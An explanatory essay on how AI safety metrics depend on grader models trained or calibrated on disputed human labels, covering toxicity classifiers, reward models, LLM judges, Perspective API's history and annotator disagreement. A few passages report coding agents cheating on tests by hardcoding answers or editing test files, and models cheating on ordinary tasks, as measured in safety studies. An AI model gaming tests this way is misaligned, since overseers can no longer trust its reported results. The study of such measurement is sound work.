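# Safety metrics that are themselves models trained on disputed labels

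## How does a model come to produce a safety score?

A safety score is a number that describes how often, or how badly, an AI system does something harmful. Developers report these scores when they release a system, and researchers use them to compare systems. Most of these systems are language models, which respond to text with text, so scoring them requires reading their output and judging whether it is harmful. In much current work, another model, called a grader, does this. A grader may be a small classifier that detects insults, a model trained on people's preferences between answers, or a general-purpose chatbot given a page of instructions.

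Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built, and that those tests inform decisions about whether to deploy the model and with which safeguards. Graders get their standard of harm from people, because their builders train them on human labels or check them against human labels. Many texts have contested labels, meaning that informed people disagree about them because of differences in values, experience or reading, and not only because someone made a mistake.

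People can do all the reading themselves, and on small tests they often do, but large tests can produce too much text for that. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the toxicity test in HELM, Stanford University's public benchmark of language models, in which 37 models each continue 1,000 prompts five times. That makes 185,000 texts for one part of the benchmark. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, lists 8.5 million conversations from contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Reading those conversations at one minute each would take one person about seventy working years.

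Cost is another reason to use a model as the grader, especially where only a specialist can tell whether an answer is dangerous. RAND, the American research institute, describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on large evaluations, though it also finds existing model judges biased and fragile. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that people who label highly toxic text risk lasting psychological harm, which is a reason to use a model even if human labour were free.

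### From a concept to a percentage

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project, or building explosives, and whether a helpful answer is harmless or harmful depends on which it is. Suppose the chatbot replies with a figure and a sentence about igniters. Before that reply can become part of a published percentage, people have to make a series of choices about it, and different people usually make each one.

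Whoever commissions or publishes the test picks the concept, meaning the kind of harm to measure. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes this choice unusually openly. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and industry partners helped to identify them. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a great deal. The firework question has obvious innocent uses, so it would not qualify as a harmful request. This is a defensible way to avoid contested labels, but a high score on the index does not show how a model handles the cases people argue over.

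The test's designers then write an explicit definition of the concept, fixed for the purpose of measurement. A concept defined this way is called a construct. The choice of definition affects how a response scores. Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores comments, measures toxicity, roughly the sort of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. A polite reply about firework igniters should score close to zero on that construct, and so should a polite recipe for a bomb. Anthropic's account of a safety evaluation instead starts from whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The igniter reply is hard to judge under that definition.

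Annotators, the people who label examples, need more than a one-line definition. The research team or a contractor writes them a rubric, which is a policy with criteria, examples and rulings on awkward cases. These rulings might cover whether a reply counts as harmful when nothing in the request points to bad intent, or when the same figure appears in any chemistry textbook. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes that, for test items generally, two domain experts working independently should reach the same verdict. The firework reply would probably fail this standard if the rubric left intent open.

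Suppose five annotators read the reply and three mark it harmful. The dataset's builders must decide which label to store. A majority vote gives "harmful" and discards the two dissenting labels, while an average gives 0.6. The annotators could also discuss their disagreement and agree on a label. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how a team there used this method in a project that classifies reported AI incidents with a language model. Reviewers worked independently, then resolved their disagreements to produce one consensus label for each incident.

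When engineers fit or configure the grader to labels like these, they also choose what text it receives. The reply alone contains only a number and a remark about igniters, so including the request gives the grader at least some evidence of intent. The grader then returns a raw score for the firework reply, say 0.62.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. A reply that scores 0.62 is harmful if the threshold is 0.5 and fine if it is 0.7. Researchers who use Perspective commonly set it at 0.5, a convention from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web sentences for provoking toxic continuations. (Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the original paper counted scores of 0.5 and above as toxic, while its code counted only scores above 0.5.) In live products, the threshold is openly a matter of policy. Anthropic set a wider safety margin around the classifiers for its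 model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so that they would catch more harmful requests, even though they would also block more innocent ones. The two settings reflect different views of which mistake is worse, so neither is an error.

Finally, the publisher turns many verdicts into one headline figure. Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would rank first on refusals alone. It gives refusals more weight. The exact weighting is another choice, and changing it could reverse the ranking of a model that refuses too many harmless requests and one that complies with too many harmful ones.

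### Three kinds of grader

A toxicity classifier takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its builders collect comments, have several annotators mark each one as toxic or not, and fit a neural network to the marks. During training the network incurs a penalty on each comment, usually

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the network's output and y is the label. If the builders store the share of annotators who said "toxic", so that y = 0.6 when six out of ten did, the penalty is smallest at p = 0.6. The output is then a forecast about readers: roughly six in ten people like these annotators would object. It doesn't measure how bad the comment is. A mild remark that most people find slightly rude can outscore a vicious one whose meaning most of them miss. If the builders store majority votes instead, a comment that split the annotators six to four trains the network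 towards exactly the same target as one they all condemned.

A reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same request, A and B, and say which they prefer. The builders take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it so that these numbers predict the choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before there were chatbots:

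P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and using r as a safety score with a rule such as "anything below zero is unsafe" needs some justification from outside the model. Disagreement among annotators produces a small gap between scores. When they split 60 to 40, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41; when they split 95 to 5, it is about 2.9. The same gap of 0.41 could come from annotators who all had weak preferences, or from two camps with strong opposing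 preferences, one a little larger than the other.

The third kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model that rates or classifies another model's output according to a written rubric. A typical prompt contains the rubric, the user's request, the response and an instruction to answer in a fixed form, such as "harmful" or "harmless", or a score from 1 to 5. The builders don't need to train anything. They can also ask the judge to compare two responses, give it a model answer to compare against, or take the consensus of several judges. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations lists all of these methods, and says that model graders can handle nuance and open-ended answers that code cannot. For example, a program can search replies for "I can't help with that", but a chatbot may refuse in other words, or apologise and then comply. The guide also says that model graders' verdicts can vary from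 run to run, cost more than running code, and need calibration against people.

Calibrating an LLM judge often means rewriting its prompt. The MIT team measured how well its human reviewers agreed with one another and used that as the target. When a language model's agreement with the consensus labels fell well short of the target, the team revised the prompt until the model met it. Several leading models met the target on three of the five classification schemes without prompt changes. Human labels thus shape an LLM judge even when nobody trains it on them, because people keep the prompt that best reproduces the labels.

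Guard models fall between classifiers and judges. They are language models trained specifically for moderation, often small enough to run on every message, and they take the policy as part of the prompt. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both work this way. An operator who decides to allow questions about fireworks can edit the policy without retraining the model, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and new training.

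### What the headline figures count

Pozzobon and colleagues define the three summary figures that toxicity research mostly uses. For all three, the language model writes k continuations, commonly 25, of each prompt in a set, and the grader scores every continuation.

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's k continuations, averaged over prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores above 0.5.
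- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that the grader classifies as toxic.

These three metrics can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose one prompt's four continuations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and another's score 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.55. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts produced a continuation above the threshold. Toxic fraction is 12.5%, because one of the eight continuations is above it, so a writer could honestly quote the same scores either to alarm readers or to calm them.

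Toxicity probability also depends on the number of continuations. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, toxicity probability is about 40% with 25 continuations and about 10% with five. HELM uses five, so its toxicity probabilities are not comparable with those from a study that followed the original protocol, even if the model, prompts and grader are identical.

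For deliberate attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an output graded harmful. An attack might disguise the request, use role-play, or lead up to the request through a long conversation. Here too, the rate depends on the denominator. One set of Gray Swan's contest figures includes 157,308 breaks, or successful attacks, in about 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. In the same set, 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) managed at least one break. Whether a model that fails on one attempt in 36 is robust depends on how many attempts an attacker gets.

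### Reading a grader against human labels

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the grader's verdicts are right. Researchers check how often they are right by comparing them with labels that people give to a sample of the outputs. These human labels are the reference labels. The invented example below has 1,000 outputs.

| | Annotators: harmful | Annotators: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
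| Grader flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Grader passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If we assume for now that the annotators are right, we can calculate four quantities from the table. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, 855 out of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A report that relied on the grader alone would give the harm rate as 12.5%, because the grader flags 125 of the 1,000 outputs.

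Sensitivity and specificity describe how the grader treats each kind of output. Precision also depends on the proportion of outputs that are harmful. If a safer model produces 100 harmful outputs in 10,000, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the grader flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to 14%. The reported harm rate is 5.75% when the true rate is 1%, so a model that has become ten times safer appears only about twice as safe. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the reported harm rate.

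Raw agreement is a poor summary for a similar reason. In the table the grader and the annotators agree on 935 outputs out of 1,000, which sounds excellent until one notices that a grader that flagged nothing would agree on 900. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect by chance, p_e, if both sides kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random:

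kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The grader flags 12.5% of outputs and the annotators flag 10%. By chance, both would label 1.25% of outputs "harmful" (0.125 × 0.10) and 78.75% "harmless" (0.875 × 0.90), so p_e is 0.80. Kappa is then (0.935 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0, which the grader that flags nothing would get, means agreement no better than chance.

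Kappa also depends on the base rate of harmful outputs. When the same grader scores the safer model, raw agreement rises slightly to about 95% but kappa falls to about 0.22, even though the grader treats harmful and harmless outputs exactly as before. A kappa reported without the base rate is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing kappas from two test sets can be badly misleading.

### Which published claims rest on graders

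Published percentages seldom come with information about the grader. In mid-November 2026, Gray Swan reported that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The difference is large and quite possibly real. But "cheated" is a judgment, and the tracker's front page doesn't identify whether a program, a person or a model made it.

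*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, presents Stanford's 2024 safety benchmark, which put 24 language models through five tests. One test, on social bias, uses multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. The other four cover violence, fraud, harassment, sexual content and deception, among other things. They all use a language model to evaluate how harmful the responses are, so most of the benchmark's safety results are LLM judgments.

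*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where it was easy to cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into the code or editing the test files. It then looked for cheating with ordinary software (tests the agents had not seen and a check for edited files) and with LLM judges, and compared these methods with human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is good evidence for using a judge to detect this kind of cheating, but weaker evidence for using one on harms where most of the work is judging ambiguous cases.

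Sometimes the comparison involves no human labels. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. After each response the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, itself a prompted model, flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which is what engineers need to know if they want a cheaper substitute for it. They are only as good as that classifier for measuring how much misuse the method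 catches, because a harmful conversation that both models pass counts as a success.

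## What did Perspective API measure, and why did research depend on it?

Perspective API is the best-documented case of a whole field adopting one grader. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help news sites moderate their comment sections. Researchers studying political debate and language models then began using it, and it became the standard measure of toxicity. The service closes on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed how researchers had used it and concluded that it was never fit for the central role they gave it.

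### From comment sections to research

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The meeting convinced the developers that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that human moderators could not read comments fast enough to prevent it. Following from that diagnosis, Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone leave ...".

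To train the main model, Jigsaw asked workers on Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) includes sample comments on climate change, of which "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" scored high and "Climate changes naturally" scored low. Jigsaw never offered the score as a measure of accuracy, so the second comment could score low despite being poor climate science.

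Perspective's mistakes were easy to find. On launch day, 23 February 2017, *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (Roberts, 2017) reported that "nice work, libtard" scored 4% and that the harmless "life's a bitch" scored very high. Lucas Dixon, a Jigsaw scientist, replied that the aim was a tool good enough to make decent commenters willing to join in, not perfect accuracy. That is a sensible standard for a moderation aid. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation, so a person would often see the 4% comment and could overrule the score, but a researcher who averages a million scores does not see the individual comments.

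Researchers had practical reasons to use the service anyway. It was free, while some commercial classifiers charged for each item. It returned a single score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second, and the text needed no preparation. It eventually covered 18 languages, though Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that it scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. The timing also helped, because online abuse was a growing public concern and Germany passed a law in 2017 that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Google's name and the involvement of Wikipedia and the *New York Times* gave the tool credibility before anyone had validated it for research. By February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) was reporting 500 million requests a day.

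After that, Perspective's popularity became a reason to use it. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM both used Perspective to score language models, so anyone who wanted to compare a new model with the published figures had to use it too. Developers also built it into their tools. For example, garak, a program that probes language models for weaknesses, has detectors that send text to Perspective and need a Perspective key to run.

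Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google decided to stop the project. Jigsaw has since announced its end in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, citing the evolution of AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw also says it will not help users migrate.

### What 241 papers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen of these are critiques of the tool. The authors sorted the other 223 by use:

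| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Social science, such as studies of online political debate | 50 |
| Filtering of the text used to train language models | 29 |

The total of 241 papers is probably too low, because the main search missed 12 of them, which turned up only when the authors traced the origins of datasets. The categories are less certain than the total. One author assigned them from the passages around each mention of the tool, and a language model given the same passages chose the same category about 80% of the time. The authors rechecked every disagreement by hand and changed three labels.

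Of the 223 papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so any error in its scores directly affected their findings. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 83 baseline papers did not establish how large those errors were, because they measured agreement with a benchmark's labels. Some benchmarks label a different construct, such as hate speech. Others do label toxicity, but their labels usually come from the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data, so high agreement shows only that the model learned the scheme.

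### Did the score measure toxicity?

Social scientists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. Agreement with labels is not enough to establish construct validity, because the labels may not measure the property either. Hartmann and colleagues find problems at almost every step between the idea of toxicity and the number researchers published.

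Critics of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity begin with its premise that toxic comments drive people away. They cite a field experiment in which researchers removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and the participants then spent less time there and read less. Other studies found that hostility towards the opposing political side was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic Twitter conversations drew larger and deeper trees of replies. These findings do not refute the premise outright, because scrolling through a feed is not the same as taking part in a discussion, and a few people can argue at length in a thread that everyone else has abandoned. Jigsaw could also point to a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back a post after seeing someone harassed. But the evidence does support the narrower conclusion that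 the same comment repels some readers and attracts others, which is still a problem for the definition because a score based on the text alone cannot capture that difference.

The premise fits language models even less well, because there is no discussion to leave when a model continues a sentence from the web, as in RealToxicityPrompts.

The annotators also worked from a broader definition than the one Jigsaw published, so the model learned a broader category than its users read about. Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The instructions to annotators, which Rieder and Skop reproduce, covered rude comments "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Either criterion was enough, and "somewhat likely" is a lower bar than "likely". Annotators could therefore mark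 a rude joke as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave, or a polite comment so long and off-topic that readers might leave.

Besides its main toxicity score, Perspective returns scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw defines each attribute in a sentence but does not explain how they relate to toxicity or to one another. Some researchers used the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech and acknowledged that the two differ. Others presented the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, incivility or model safety without mentioning that these differ from toxicity.

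Perspective also scores text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Most classifiers of its time worked the same way, but this can cause serious errors. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, which included denunciations of hate speech that quoted or referred to it. Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of these correctly. A chatbot's answer can easily exceed 501 characters, but Hartmann and colleagues add that the system scored only the first 501 of any text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation.

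A Perspective score is harder to interpret than it looks. According to documentation that a user quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. But Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, and hardly any real collection of text has that balance.

For example, suppose a set contains 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments, and 50 of the 1,000 score about 0.8. If the scores are accurate probabilities for this set, 40 of those 50 comments are toxic and 10 are harmless, so 8% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones receive this score. Now suppose only 50 of every 1,000 comments on a news site are toxic. If the same percentages hold, 4 toxic comments and 19 harmless ones score about 0.8, so only about 17% of the comments with that score are toxic, not 80%. A higher score still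 means a greater chance of toxicity, which is enough for a moderator sorting a queue. But a researcher who wants to measure how much toxicity there is needs scores that are accurate probabilities on that site.

Researchers also chose a threshold for each study, and not all of them used the 0.5 of RealToxicityPrompts. In the same GitHub discussion, the user mentions 0.7 as the level for social scientists, and the maintainers of Detoxify, a rival classifier, call 0.7 a good starting point for their own tool. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the manual for a commenting system that many news sites use, gives a default of 0.8. Jigsaw recommended thresholds, but researchers had validated them only for particular collections of text, and many papers did not report which threshold they used.

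### Tests on politics and news

These objections matter more because Perspective's scores often did not match human judgement on political material. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with people's ratings of civility in American news. The scores rose with incivility, but they agreed with the human ratings only 51% of the time, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Perspective missed sarcasm and snark, and it overestimated incivility on PBS and Fox.

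Hartmann and colleagues report a later test, by Gervais, Dye and Chin, on tweets by members of Congress. People coded the tweets for political incivility, and the researchers then checked how well Perspective could pick out the uncivil ones. They measured this with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. A grader with a precision of 64% and a sensitivity of 80% has an F1 of 0.71. Perspective's highest F1 on the tweets across all thresholds was 0.33, so a different threshold could not have improved it. A grader would get that score if, for example, it found half of the uncivil tweets and three quarters of its flags were wrong.

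F1, like precision, falls with the base rate. The grader with an F1 of 0.71 would score only 0.24 if the base rate dropped from 10% to 1%. So an F1 of 0.33 does not by itself show how much of the problem is due to Perspective and how much to the rarity of uncivil tweets. Whatever the cause, a score that low means that most of the flags are wrong, most of the uncivil tweets go unflagged, or both.

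Yet published claims rest on this use of the tool. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied what they call a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the study among those that use the toxicity score for a different construct without acknowledging the mismatch. The trend may still be real, because a classifier that makes the same errors at the same rate every year can track change well. But politicians' subjects and vocabulary also change over a decade, and if the errors changed with them, the 23% partly reflects the change in errors. Motte, who studied congressional tweets from 2017 to 2022, also used Perspective's score as the main measure. As a useful precaution, Motte also had a language model code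 each tweet under a definition that was written for political speech and excludes respectful criticism.

### In Perspective's defence

Much of the case against Perspective rests on evidence that Jigsaw supplied. Its staff published examples of the tool's false alarms in slides hosted by Data Council, including a score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival. They also ran a public competition to reduce such errors. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public dataset from the same line of work, contains more than 100,000 comments with labels from several annotators each and some demographic data about those annotators. Jigsaw later released individual annotators' labels for another large set of comments so that others could study disagreement directly, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* describes. Rieder and Skop could not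 establish exactly what was in the proprietary data behind the main model, and information about recent updates was no longer public, but they found that Jigsaw had disclosed far more than large platforms usually do.

Researchers who chose an academic classifier over Perspective could have ended up with worse measurements. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a representative day of Twitter posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than the models academics had built.

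Hartmann and colleagues also admit that their critique has a visibility bias. Perspective's failures are well documented because its makers published so much about it, and nobody can compile a similar record for competitors that keep their data and methods private. The number of documented failures is therefore no evidence that Perspective was worse than those competitors. This seems right, and it should worry anyone who plans to switch to a closed tool because they have heard less about its faults.

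### What could replace it?

From Perspective's failures, Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | What went wrong with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a citable version and record it with every result | Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers |
| Validity | State the construct and where it stops applying | The definition of toxicity was vague |
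| Context | Take account of speaker, target and earlier messages | The model scored isolated text |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree | The score assumed an even split of toxic and non-toxic text |
| Languages | Validate and report each language separately | Performance varied between languages |
| Independence | Be open source, free of company control and separate from the models it evaluates | One company owned the tool, which both filtered training data and graded the resulting models |
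| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation scheme to audit | Outsiders could not trace the causes of bias |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve their disagreements | One label averaged the disagreements away |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the fixes | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Draw money from several institutions | The only funder left |

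Most of the requirements on the list would suit any measuring instrument. Only those on uncertainty and legitimacy assume that the concept being measured is disputed, and only the one on context is specific to abusive language. The paper derives the list from one tool's history and does not test it on a working successor. Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy, as the paper acknowledges, because identifying who is speaking to whom and publishing facts about annotators both require holding more personal data.

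No existing candidate comes close to meeting all ten. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, solves the problem of disappearance because anyone can download a copy and run the same model in ten years. But its builders trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's construct and any flaws in it. It covers seven languages. Its builders warn in the documentation that it rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Perspective also failed to account for context in this way.

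OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service that sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, most closely repeats researchers' earlier dependence on Perspective API. It is free, OpenAI controls it, and researchers access it through a name that always points to the latest model, so a researcher who repeats a measurement next year may be using a different model. Hartmann and colleagues find that the endpoint fails on both reproducibility and validity.

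Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma look more promising. Both are guard models with downloadable weights, and the user defines harm in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues count this as progress on context, though it is partial at best. A policy can specify that quoting a slur to condemn it is acceptable, but the model still needs enough of the conversation to recognise the quotation. Whoever writes the prompt also chooses the construct, so two laboratories using the same guard model with different prompts are measuring different things. Researchers have been no more careful about recording prompt versions than model versions. A study that publishes its exact prompt and model version avoids the worst of these problems, but it still has to show that the policy captures the harm it names.

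All four candidates come from companies, so none fully meets the independence requirement. Institutions that could support a better option do exist. In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit consortium MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. Until a successor exists, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights reported next to them. They also want anyone who uses an LLM judge for toxicity to disclose its settings and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives.

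Between May and August 2026, they also ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks, about 6.2 million records, through Perspective and archived the scores they obtained for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in unsupported languages, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each record, the archive holds an identifier, six scores and the time of the query, which is the nearest available substitute for a version number. It omits the texts, partly to respect the original licences, so users have to get those from the source datasets, and some may no longer be available.

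Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier's scores on old text with Perspective's. The paper warns against using it for more than historical comparison. That warning is sound, because a successor tuned to reproduce these scores would also reproduce their errors. The archive contains only the 2026 model's scores, so it cannot confirm results from earlier versions. It also cannot score new text, so after 31 December nobody will be able to add another language model to HELM's toxicity ranking using the grader that produced it.

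## Whose judgement is in the labels when annotators disagree?

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that at least ten people had each rated, and merged the ratings for each comment into one label. Builders of other graders usually do some merging too. The merging method matters mainly when annotators disagree, because it then determines whose view the grader learns. Some disagreement is error, which builders should try to remove. The rest is a real difference of opinion, and reducing it to a single label favors one side and hides the disagreement.

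### Why annotators disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to find. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They dropped 19 raters, about 15%, for poor work such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often, and the team says more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from leftover noise.

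Another way to find noise is to ask the same person twice. In Jigsaw's set of 1.8 million comments, some annotators rated the same comment more than once. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found that these annotators contradicted their own earlier label 29% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic.

A vague rubric produces disagreement even among careful annotators. Jigsaw told annotators to mark comments that were "somewhat likely" to make someone leave a discussion. Two annotators could agree on how likely a comment was to make someone leave and still disagree about whether that counted as "somewhat likely".

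Annotators also disagree when a request lacks context. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) collected harm ratings for 150 requests to a chatbot. One request that divided annotators was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A public health student might send it, and so might someone in danger. Annotators who picture different senders will give different ratings even if they have the same values.

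*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers who simply try to minimise disagreement are likely to conceal causes like these. Few studies measure how common each cause is, because annotators rarely explain themselves. One exception is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, recorded pairs of them discussing their differences, and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause.

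| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Ambiguity about how far the proposal answered the question behind it | 5% |
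| Other | 19% |

Misreading and confusing text account for 23% of the disagreements, and different expectations and priorities account for 44%. More careful reading would not remove the second group. These disagreements were about research proposals, so the shares may be quite different for safety labels on chatbot replies, but I know of no reason to expect error to dominate there.

### Who the annotators are and what they believe

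Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs predict what they find toxic. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did more conservative people (−0.37). People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45).

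The annotators' race mattered much less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59, a correlation of only about 0.1 between race and rating. Balancing a pool of annotators by race therefore doesn't balance it by the beliefs that best predict the labels. Annotators with more racist beliefs were also more likely to rate AAE as toxic, so the same people can be too lenient on anti-Black posts and too harsh on AAE.

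The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. It had 571 posts and 173 annotators, and two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction as in the first study, but weaker.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores and found that, on anti-Black posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who ranked high on the racist beliefs scale. This doesn't show that Jigsaw's annotators held such beliefs. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw did not document who they were, and a classifier that missed veiled racism would produce the same pattern. Either way, a researcher who used Perspective to measure anti-Black language was using a standard closer to that of annotators who ranked high on the scale than to other annotators'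 standards.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) asked a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who identified as neither to rate the same sample. According to Aroyo and colleagues' summary, the ratings from the two specialised pools differed from the control pool's by a statistically significant amount. Separate pools make differences between groups easy to see, but they do not show how much those differences would change the final labels in an ordinary mixed pool, where members of either group are usually a minority.

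These studies concern comments and posts. DICES is closer to current safety testing because its raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people were trying to provoke it. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" was enough for the reply to count as unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for agreement in this dataset. Alpha resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, and 0.24 is much closer to chance than to full agreement.

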